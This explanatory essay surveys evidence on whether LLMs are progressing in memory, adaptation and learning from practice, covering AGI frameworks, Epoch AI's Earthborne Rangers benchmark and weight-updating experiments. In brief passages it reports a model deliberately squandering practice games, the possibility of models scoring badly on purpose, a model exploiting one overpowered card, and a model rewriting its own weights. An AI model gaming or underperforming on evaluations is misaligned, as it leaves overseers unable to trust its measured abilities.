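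The equal scores would fail the equivalence test described earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues give no margins of error, and they compare only two models, both from one developer. GPT-5's total is also slightly uncertain, since *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes 58 and the current version of the Hendrycks paper gives 57. Of the three unchanged domains, only storage is convincingly flat, because of how the models work rather than because of their scores. The researchers' own description shows that speed improved despite the equal scores.

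The overall result also depends on how the domain scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues add them. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, would be zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 because each has a zero for storage, so it would show no overall progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total, since a model with 90 points and no storage would still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores.

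In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the framework still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The three ties are therefore a year out of date as evidence about current models.

### Whether human tests suit machines

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) questions whether these tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Standardising how a test is given does not guarantee measurement invariance, which means that equal scores reflect equal ability in different groups. When a person repeats a list of words, the test measures how much they can hold in mind, but an LLM can copy the words from its context window.

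Some sample questions have a simpler flaw. One task is to watch the film *Wicked* and say who took credit for levitating Nessarose. A model that has read a plot summary could answer "Madame Morrible" without watching anything. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions to guard against memorised answers, but that would not help here, and the test would need a new film.

*a bad definition of agi*, a reply posted about a week after the paper, objects to the whole approach. Its writer asked a model to make a change and then asked whether the change was a good idea. The model answered, in effect, absolutely not. The writer compares this to a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you it looks awful. On this view, LLMs lack something that most people have but nobody has defined precisely. This is the missing-mechanism reading again, and it can't be tested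 until someone describes the mechanism in more detail.

### Workarounds and whole systems

Hendrycks and colleagues call some common uses of LLMs "capability contortions", in which a strength makes up for a weakness. One is to put everything a model needs to remember into a very long context window. They argue that this is inefficient, takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They would prefer a part of the model that keeps adjusting its weights in response to experience.

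Another is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages. This makes up for the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training. The researchers are more concerned that it also disguises the lack of a memory that grows with experience, which they think retrieval cannot replace.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) look at what a system can do rather than how it does it, and recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. As a minimum safeguard, they recommend giving the human participants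 the same tools.

The two approaches could lead to opposite conclusions about the same product. If a developer added a good notes file to a model with frozen weights, the system's memory would count as improved under DeepMind's approach, while Hendrycks and colleagues would probably still count the storage as missing.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

The DeepMind list also has ten parts, but they differ from those in *A Definition of AGI*. Eight are basic faculties:

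- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues left speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want it measured. One of the three flat results is for speed, so it is included only in lists that make speed a domain.

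In their protocol, examiners first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that an independent party has checked. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format so that one odd task does not decide the result. The examiners then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they estimate what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty, and how uncertain each estimate is.

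This would correct several weaknesses of the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but percentiles have a floor too. A system that does worse than everyone in the sample ranks at the bottom whether it gets 5% or 30% of the answers right. Examiners would have to publish the raw scores as well to show progress below the human range.

So far the framework has been used to profile only imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a $200,000 contest on the platform Kaggle to design tests for these four areas and for executive functions, with results due on 1 June 2026. A winning test could reveal a trend only after both older and newer models had been tested on it. Until then, there is little evidence that LLMs have made either no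 progress or a lot of progress in attention, for example.

### Three tests from neuropsychology

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tried to isolate individual abilities by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people. They called the set NeuroCognition and ran it on ten models. One test was Raven's matrices. Another was a spatial working memory test, in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. In the third, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player sorts cards by an unstated rule such as colour or shape. The player learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes.

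The score for the box test is

(tokens found / tokens to find) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses).

A player who finds 18 of 24 tokens and makes avoidable errors on 20% of guesses scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. An LLM keeps nothing between turns by itself, so the researchers gave it the full history of moves each time. It didn't have to remember the moves, but it still had to work out from the history which boxes were still worth opening. Eleven human volunteers averaged 0.90 without the history and 0.98 with it.

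GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it got the game as images and 0.99 when the researchers added text. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to remember the state of the game, while LLMs find it hard to use information they already have. The text added no new information, so the higher score suggests that reading the images was at least part of the problem. Stronger models made more mistakes in tracking the game, such as reopening empty boxes, than in basic reading, such as choosing boxes that did not exist, but a model that misreads a picture may also reopen an empty box.

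The study includes an older and a newer model from Google, though it was not designed to measure progress over time. On the easier image version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical runs, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.00 every time. Three runs are too few to measure the gain precisely, but the results suggest some improvement.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for adaptation, which they test with a version of card sorting that requires fewer than 15 errors. But Haznitrama and colleagues found that LLMs did best on card sorting, with more of them in the human range than on the other two tests. Both results may be correct, because the Haznitrama version supplied the history and gave more credit the sooner a model settled on each rule. Still, the zero for GPT-5 is weak evidence that LLMs cannot adapt when a rule changes.

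### Do abilities rise together?

If models that do better in one area nearly always do better in the others, an area with no progress would be surprising. Haznitrama and colleagues checked for this pattern with a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and each benchmark's correlation with that factor was above 0.76.

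People's test scores also have a common factor, called *g*. Psychologists have long argued over whether *g* is a real property of minds or just a summary of correlated scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that researchers are similarly divided over the claim that GPT-4 showed a form of general intelligence.

Suppose a newer model is two standard deviations above an older one on the LLM factor. On a benchmark with loading λ, its expected lead is 2λ standard deviations. Variation that the factor does not explain gives the difference a standard deviation of √(2(1 − λ²)). If this variation is normally distributed, the newer model has about a 5% chance of failing to lead on a benchmark with a loading of 0.76. At a loading of 0.87, which is typical if the factor explains 75% of the variation, the chance is below 1%. The newer model would therefore very probably lead on a new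 benchmark of the same kind too.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number by assuming such a factor from the start. In its formula, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

σ(a(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Each model has only one C, covering every area. If all models stayed near zero on one benchmark, the method would assign it a very high difficulty, and the index could keep rising on the strength of the others. A rising index is good evidence of broad progress but says little about whether any particular area is flat.

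METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured areas separately in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Time horizons, the length of task that models complete half the time, were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning. But both horizons were growing at a similar rate, so models were improving even in the area where they were much weaker.

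All these comparisons depend on which benchmarks exist. For their factor analysis, Haznitrama and colleagues could use only benchmarks with scores for more than 100 models, which favours tests that are cheap to run and easy to mark over tests that take 48 hours' worth of experience. Even in their study, scores on the image version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. The study had just ten models, so the true correlation could be much higher, and the result is only weak evidence that this ability hardly follows the others.

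A factor analysis cannot include an area in which every model scores zero. Correlation measures whether scores vary together, and if the scores in one area don't vary, the formula divides by zero. Long-term storage, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, would be excluded if all 156 models had frozen weights and no saved notes. We could then infer nothing about storage from the common factor, whether it explained 75% or 99% of the variation.

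People can also score normally on broad tests while having a severe deficit in one ability. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison, known in the medical literature as H.M., could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, yet his scores on intelligence tests remained normal. Abilities are correlated across the population, but nobody could have inferred from his intelligence scores that he would forget a conversation within minutes.

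## Learning from practice

Researchers can measure whether a notes file helps a system get better at a task, though whether the file counts as memory depends partly on definitions. Epoch AI built a benchmark for this, EBR-bench, in which a model plays the same card game repeatedly and keeps notes as it goes. When the benchmark came out in July 2026, practice made no visible difference to the scores. By October, some newer models were doing better with practice than without it.

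### An obscure game, played many times

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains that the benchmark's designers wanted a game at which models start out weak but nothing obvious prevents them from improving. They chose Earthborne Rangers, in which a player explores a wilderness, deals with hostile creatures and other obstacles, and pursues objectives. Few people know the game, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. It consists almost entirely of cards, so a model that is poor at reading images can still do well. The benchmark uses only the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play them, and may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

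In the original version, each model played this segment 10 or 30 times. It had the rulebook, a database of cards and a map, and was told to score as high as possible in the last fifth of its games; the earlier games were for learning. A model can meet up to 21 objectives in a playthrough, which are missions completed, rewards unlocked and certain notable events.

A single playthrough produces more text than the models can process at once. When the text reaches a set length, software replaces the older part with a summary. This step, called compaction, happens several times per game. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the models can keep specific information across compactions only by storing it in a directory of notes. The models' weights stay the same throughout, so any improvement has to come through the notes and summaries.

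The designers had a practical reason to care about this kind of learning. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that such tests can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do if it keeps improving in use. The same would be true of tests for useful abilities, since a system that did a job badly on its first day might do it well after a month.

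### Flat scores in July

In a comparison that Epoch AI published on 1 July, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each played 30 games. Their scores stayed roughly level from the first game to the last, far below one experienced human player's score of 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, models from about a year earlier, because they scored higher at the start. Epoch AI saw "no evidence" that the ability to learn on the fly had improved over the year.

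The main tactical weakness was in handling fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out, so a player who takes less fatigue gets more turns.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

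The last column follows from the one before it, because a deck has 24 cards and the figures fit the formula 24/(1 + fatigue per round), as if each round used up one card besides those lost to fatigue. Over five days, the human gets about 75 rounds and the models about 38. The models often pursued objectives without first neutralising the sources of their fatigue, and they kept doing so game after game.

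The models also tried few strategies. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck, and the strongest deck may be able to earn twice as many objectives as the weakest. A coarse classification by four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles gives 32 types of deck. With 80% of the games set aside for learning, a sensible player would try many of these types. Instead, each model used its favourite type in at least half of its practice games, and in the most extreme case in all of them. If anything, newer models explored less, since GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. In games 21 to 24 of one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro even wasted its practice by ending each playthrough as fast as it could to reach the games that counted.

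These observations make the flat result more convincing, because they show what the models were failing to learn. The scores alone would not have been enough, because each model had only one to three runs. Suppose a model's score varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 2 objectives. One run of 30 games has six games in its first fifth and six in its last, and three runs of 10 games give the same totals. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

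√(2²/6 + 2²/6) ≈ 1.15 objectives,

and the test would miss a real gain of 2 objectives more often than not. The comparison between models was noisy too. Epoch AI acknowledged that GPT-5.2 was plausibly about as good as GPT-5.5, and that a better set-up might get more out of all of them. The designers had tried letting the models run code, and had also tried two developers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, without seeing a significant improvement.

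### Handing the models the answers

A model could fail to learn through notes because it writes bad ones or because it can't use good ones. To tell these apart, the designers gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model. Epoch AI considered this a modest gain from something close to an answer key, which suggests that better notes would not help much.

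A correction later weakened that conclusion. The designers wrote a more detailed guide, with a specific deck and steps to follow, and models given it improved more than they had with the first guide. Tests with the first guide had therefore underestimated how much a model could gain from written advice, and poor notes became a more likely explanation for the flat scores. However, following specific steps is easier than applying general advice, so a model that can do the first may not be able to do much of the second.

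### Measuring practice by taking it away

On 27 July, the designers introduced a more direct measure of learning. They ran each model in two ways. In one, it played ten games, of which the last two counted. In the other, it played only two games, with instructions to score as high as possible at once. The result of a run is the better of its two scored games, and the ablated learning score is

average result with ten games − average result with two games.

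("Ablated" means that the experimenters have removed something, here the practice.) For example, suppose a model averages 10 objectives over five ten-game runs (9, 11, 10, 12 and 8) and 7 over five two-game runs (7, 6, 8, 5 and 9). Its learning score is 10 − 7 = 3 objectives.

Comparing the first and last games of a single run would be simpler but less fair. A model that has been told its early games don't count may use them to experiment and score badly on purpose, so its later improvement would look like learning. It also matters that both sides of the comparison use the better of two games. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the better of two games averages about 1.1 objectives more than a single game. Comparing the better of the last two games with the first game alone would show a gain of that size even if the model had learned nothing.

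The same update raised the number of runs to at least ten per model. At the end of July, the models still showed no benefit from practice. Their learning scores were either indistinguishable from zero or negative, which Epoch AI attributes to poor note-taking. A negative score means that a model did worse after eight practice games than with none, which could happen if it wrote down a wrong lesson and kept following it.

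### An audit, and a setting that mattered

Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, reviewed the original version of EBR-bench under contract to Epoch AI and reported on 31 July. It found the game "extremely well constructed" but thought the benchmark was weaker as a test of continual learning because it did too little to draw out the models' abilities. The auditors saw agents leave contradictions in their notes and fill the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. They suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before a compaction, and giving them substantially more games.

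The designers agreed that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the most a model could learn. But they rejected most of the suggestions, because they consider keeping good notes and coping with compaction part of the ability they want to measure. Both positions are reasonable. A harness that gives models every help is the better test of whether LLMs can learn from practice at all, while a bare harness is the better test of whether today's products do so without special arrangements. The July headline, that AI doesn't get better at this game with practice, is about today's products without such arrangements, but readers could easily take it to mean that LLMs can't learn from practice at all.

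The designers tried longer runs of 18 games but dropped them in September because they cost a lot and consistently showed no additional effect.

The length at which compaction happens greatly affected scores. In the designers' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with a threshold of 250,000 tokens than with one near its maximum, while Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored 11.9 points lower. These differences amount to about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives out of 21, so a technical setting unrelated to the game could change a score by as much as the first strategy guide had. From 11 August, Epoch AI ran each model at both settings and reported the better result. Three days later, it still described AI as having shown little, if any, improvement from repeated play.

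### Thirteen people and the same game

The expert score in the July report came from one player's memory of a recent game. For a better comparison, the designers recruited 15 people from their personal and professional networks between 15 July and 15 August. Some had played Earthborne Rangers before. Two dropped out early, leaving 13.

The participants and the models used text interfaces built on the same game engine and had the same information about the game. The participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25% for scoring at least 10 objectives and 50% for at least 15. The designers labelled the first threshold "better than AI" and the second "expert performance". The best participant scored all 21 objectives.

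Epoch AI had to calculate learning differently for people. A model can play a fresh two-game run with no memory of the ten-game run, but a person can't forget the game. The human learning score is the better score from the last two games minus the better score from the first two. Someone who scores 4 and 6 in the first two games and 11 and 13 in the last two has a learning score of 13 − 6 = 7.

People knew their first games didn't count, which may make them look like faster learners than they are. The designers checked the records of play and found nobody who treated the early games as throwaways, so the effect is probably small. People could also stop practising early by declaring that their next two games would be scored, and anyone who did this when they felt ready had an advantage over a model with a fixed schedule. There were 13 participants, and some already knew the game, so the human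 average is a rough reference point rather than an estimate for people in general.

### The card that solved the game

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, then did far better than any earlier model. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page summarising the work of one of the benchmark's designers, states that Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card lets a player bypass much of the game's difficulty, including the need to manage fatigue and travel efficiently. Earlier models had also used the card, but unlike the best human participant, none had worked out how much it could do.

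On 22 September, the designers banned the card and removed it from all the reference material. They wanted to measure learning across the whole game instead of whether a model could find "one weird trick". They checked several other leading models with and without the card and found no significant difference, so they think older scores are still comparable.

One objection to the ban is that practice is meant to help players find tricks like this. A chess player who discovers an unbeatable opening has learned something about chess, and it would be odd to forbid the opening and then ask whether the player can learn. The ban can be defended because a game that depends on a single insight measures learning poorly. Once a model has the insight, its score goes to 21 and can't show any further learning.

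Astra's perfect scores also don't show by themselves that it learned from practice. If it saw what the card could do while reading the card database before its first game, it would score 21 with or without eight practice games, and its learning score would be zero. If it discovered this in its sixth game and wrote it down, the same scores would be excellent evidence of learning. Only a comparison with two-game runs could distinguish these cases.

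Since Astra's release, leading models have on average outperformed the median human participant and occasionally matched the best one, according to Epoch AI. This is a large change from July, but like the July comparison between older and newer models, it shows how well models play, not how much they gain from practice.

### Gains from practice by October

In its October reply to the audit, Epoch AI reported the first clear gains from practice. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 earned 5 more objectives with ten games than with two, while other leading models gained between 2 and 3. Overall, Epoch AI judges that models have become modestly better at learning through notes, and that more capable models take better notes.

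The benchmark had changed a good deal in the meantime.

| | 1 July | From 22 September |
|---|---|---|
| Games in a run | 10 or 30 | 10 |
| Result of a run | average of the last fifth of games | better of the last two games |
| Runs per model | 1 to 3 | 5 |
| Evidence of learning | trend across games | ten-game result minus two-game result |
| Cards | all allowed | one banned by default |

The designers had already applied the new measure in late July and found nothing above zero, so it can't explain the gains by itself. Newer models are probably the main reason. But the designers also changed the prompt in August to make it clearer that the model has to discover the objectives itself, fixed a bug in the game engine, and added an optional harness in which a lead agent can send up to four subagents to play games at once. The clearest test would be to run GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 under the current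 rules, with ten games and with two. If their learning scores stayed at zero, that would point to the newer models as the source of the gains.

The reply doesn't include margins of error, so it is harder to judge how reliable the gains are. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 objectives, and both averages come from five runs, the standard error of a learning score is √(2²/5 + 2²/5) ≈ 1.26. A 95% interval would then extend at least 2.5 objectives either way. A gain of 5 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but a gain of 2 in a single model could. Several models with gains of 2 to 3 are better evidence than any one alone, provided they aren't just the ones that happened to do well.

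The gain of 5 also comes from one of several settings, and the largest of several noisy results tends to be too high. The designers now plan to test new models with the card banned, with the card allowed, and with subagents. The setting matters because most of a gain could come from a single discovery when the card is allowed, or from several agents exploring at once when there are subagents.

None of this supports the claim that models have made zero progress in learning from practice. The July result was careful. The game was unfamiliar, scores were well away from the ceiling, and there was an explanation of what was going wrong. But the result held for less than four months, and a strong case for no progress would need several years of flat scores on more than one test. The October figures come from one game and a few runs, so they show that some models now learn something from practice,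 but not how much they would learn in a different task.

No newer result has replaced them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which lists work up to 18 November, includes a report on how two later models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, perform on real work tasks, but no further report on EBR-bench.

### Notes in place of new weights

The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives a reason to expect gains of this kind without a breakthrough in training. At the end of each task, the model writes short memories that stay in its context window from then on, such as that a company prefers to communicate in German. It also writes detailed documentation that it can look up when needed. The post's writer argues that for most practical purposes this can substitute for changing the weights.

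Writing good notes is hard because the model has to distinguish what it learned during the task from what was already in its weights, which a fresh copy of itself would also know. It then has to predict how the fresh copy will react to the note. Older models often saved irrelevant facts, or brought up a saved fact where it didn't belong. The writer expected this to improve over 2026 and 2027 as models became more capable, and the notes in EBR-bench have so far improved.

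Developers could also train for it directly. The post sketches a method in which a model finishes a task and writes notes, and new copies, given those notes, then attempt the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward depends on how well all the copies do, with a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks are meant to teach the model when to ignore its notes. The writer had not tested the idea.

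One limit is the space for memories in the context window. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the current task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it fills the other half in 500,000/10,000 = 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space lasts 500 days. The writer thinks this is long enough, because a new model will usually have arrived by then and can take over the notes and compress them.

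A deeper limit is that notes carry information, and the writer concedes that gains in general intelligence would still have to wait for the next model. Some skills may fall between information and general intelligence. In Earthborne Rangers, a note can record which deck worked best, where a reward is hidden, or the advice to avoid fatigue, but the player still has to judge each round which threat to deal with and how many cards that is worth. People acquire this sort of judgment by practising, and they often can't put it into words. A test that separately reported how much practice improved deck choice and how much it improved fatigue would show whether notes can carry this judgment. EBR-bench recorded fatigue and travel for an internal analysis of learning, so the data may already exist.

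### Practice in other games and longer jobs

StarSkirmish, a test released in October, lets models carry lessons forward in a program instead of in notes. McPheeters (2026) explains in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* that each model gets one hour to write a bot, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. During the hour, the model can run practice games, see how the bot loses and rewrite the code. The score is the finished bot's average win rate against other bots, many of them written by people, over five runs per model.

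The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots on the roster. This fits the view that current models can learn from practice, but it's only a correlation across models. A model that is better at programming may finish a working bot sooner and have more time to practise, so programming skill could explain both the practice and the score. Giving each model a second hour-long run without practice games would show whether practice itself raises the score, much as the two-game runs do in EBR-bench. The models also practise against some of the opponents used for scoring, so a bot may improve by exploiting those opponents' habits. GPT-6 Astra came first, but its bots won only 7% of their games against three of the top human-written bots.

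Doubao's *EdgeBench* (2026), from the AI brand of the Chinese company ByteDance, measures learning over much longer periods. Its tasks run for at least 12 hours, and some for more than 72, with feedback from the environment along the way. Doubao presents a high score as reflecting what an agent learns. Long tasks give an agent more time to learn from experience, but a score can also rise over 12 hours because the agent has done more work. Someone who spends a day on a jigsaw puzzle will have placed more pieces by evening than by noon without having become any better at jigsaws. To isolate learning, an examiner would have to give the agent a second, similar task and compare its progress with that of an agent starting fresh.

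Neither test contradicts the October figures from EBR-bench, but neither provides the independent confirmation they need. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) reports that models that could barely beat Slay the Spire, a popular deck-building video game, were followed within months by models that win over 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. This doesn't provide that confirmation either, because it compares one generation of models with another, and a model could play at that level from its first game without ever improving.

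## Learning after training and from little data

The systems that improved at Earthborne Rangers did so through their notes, and their weights never changed. Many researchers reserve the term "continual learning" for a network that goes on adjusting its weights after release and keeps the new knowledge without losing the old. Sceptics assert "no progress" on this more firmly than on almost anything else. They say much the same about data efficiency, which is a separate ability, since a network could update its weights every day and still need a million examples to learn each new thing.

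### Why new learning damages old

Consider a network with only two weights, *a* and *b*. Its answer to question 1 is *a* + *b*, and the right answer is 2. Training on question 1 with both weights starting at zero raises them equally and stops at *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. The network's answer to question 2 is *a*, and the right answer is 3. Training on question 2 then raises *a* from 1 to 3 and leaves *b* alone, because *b* has no effect on that answer. The network's answer to question 1 is now 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2. Both answers would be right with *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, and training that alternated between the two questions would have reached those values.

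Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen saw this happen in 1989 in a network that learned to add 1 to other digits and then to add 2. After a single round of practice adding 2, it could no longer add 1 properly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, modern LLMs still forget in this way, and some evidence suggests that larger ones forget more.

The usual remedy is to mix old material in with the new. Adam Ibrahim, Benjamin Thérien and colleagues tested this on models of up to 10 billion parameters in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). They adjusted how much each training step changed the model and replayed a small share of the old text. The resulting models matched ones retrained from scratch on the old and new data together. Developers can therefore update a model's weights without starting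 again, but they do it in large batches between releases, with data they have prepared.

Another remedy, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but would take an unwieldy number of notes to turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

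Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is much more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The best-known results for that algorithm concern a different failure, in which a network gets worse at learning new tasks after learning many in a row. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), by Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues, accuracy on a long series of image tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th. Continual backprop, which resets a few little-used units at a time, prevented the decline. These networks were tiny compared with an LLM, so the results give little idea of whether the method would work on one.

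The evidence is thin partly because of the tests the field has chosen. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly studied networks that learn to recognise new categories while remembering the old ones. Learning to recognise zebras without forgetting horses doesn't show that a network could learn an office job.

### Why released models stay frozen

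Forgetting is only one reason to freeze a model's weights at release. Transformer notes that malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist if it learned from every piece of feedback. Privacy is another problem, because the model might reveal to one customer something it learned from another. Giving each customer a separate set of weights would avoid this but cost more to store and run, though LoRA reduces the cost considerably.

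Safety testing also depends on fixed weights. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a single model that doesn't change. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, said at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning. Developers therefore keep the weights frozen partly by choice, so the lack of learning in today's products is weaker evidence about what they could build than it first appears.

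### Experiments in updating the weights

A model can write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues gave a model with 7 billion parameters a short passage and had it write out the passage's implications. They then trained the model on this material and tested it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing material that led to better answers.

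| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own material, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and its own material, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

The model answered without access to the text, so the new facts were in its weights. But when the researchers gave it one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse.

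Researchers at Georgia Tech tried a related method, called Synapse, on events that no model could have read about. Inc. Russia reports that they invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 football World Cup. Another language model turned these into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, which were used to train the model under test. Google's Gemma 3 then answered 79% of questions correctly, against 54% with one of the best rival methods, and Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 74% against 63%. The updated models were sometimes worse than a database search at giving exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane. The researchers have not tested whether Synapse can keep a model up to date with real news, which would require many updates in a row.

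Google Research has changed the design of the network instead. Its Titans architecture adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it meets surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, combines fast weights that change immediately with slow weights that stay stable to protect older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers (the networks behind most LLMs) on several benchmarks. But it had only 0.76 to 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro, and the benchmarks did not test whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less".

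A preprint of 16 November 2026 by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues describes a model editing its own weights directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the 27-billion-parameter model received its own weights, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace for writing code. It could test each edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. Under the main protocol it submitted three edits, and the best raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the third gain was too small to distinguish from luck. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

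Continual learning requires gains to accumulate, but each session started again from the original weights. Models can take in new facts through their weights, and sometimes improve a skill, but none of these experiments shows a large model doing so over a long series of updates drawn from ordinary use.

### A bottleneck or an engineering problem

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called continual learning a huge bottleneck. He hosts a podcast on AI and had spent perhaps a hundred hours building LLM tools to help produce it. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first suggestions were bad. They improved after he rewrote several paragraphs and told it what was wrong, but the model lost everything it had learned about his taste when the session ended. He compared the usual workaround, writing instructions for the next session, to teaching the saxophone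 by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student written instructions. He put even odds on AI learning on the job as well as people do by 2032.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the problem matters. He argued that people start a job knowing far less than LLMs do and rely on learning as they go. He also described a different weakness, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which the podcast used as the interview's subtitle. If he is right, unfreezing the weights would not be enough, because a model that generalizes badly would also learn the wrong lessons from its experience.

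Anthropic's researchers were more hopeful. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expected continued scaling alone to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argued that LLMs could transform the economy without continual learning.

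These people are partly talking about different things. Patel wants an assistant that is better at its job after six months, and would not care how it improved. Amodei has suggested that a longer context window might be enough, which would leave the weights frozen. Such improvement could prove Amodei right without refuting the claim that learning in the weights has made no progress.

### Can a frozen network imitate learning?

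Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argues that no context window can fully substitute for changing the weights. He imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, adjusting its weights over a million rounds. A transformer trains on the record to predict the program's next move at every stage. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play by making whatever move it predicts.

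A transformer trained on the record of another program's learning may imitate the program's beginner and expert stages equally well. The original program would keep improving after the record ends and find strategies that are not in it, but Byrnes says the transformer would not. With fixed weights, it would have to work out what millions of changes to the other network's weights would have produced, and he says the only practical way to do that is to make the changes. He grants that an imitator with unlimited computing power could keep improving in this way.

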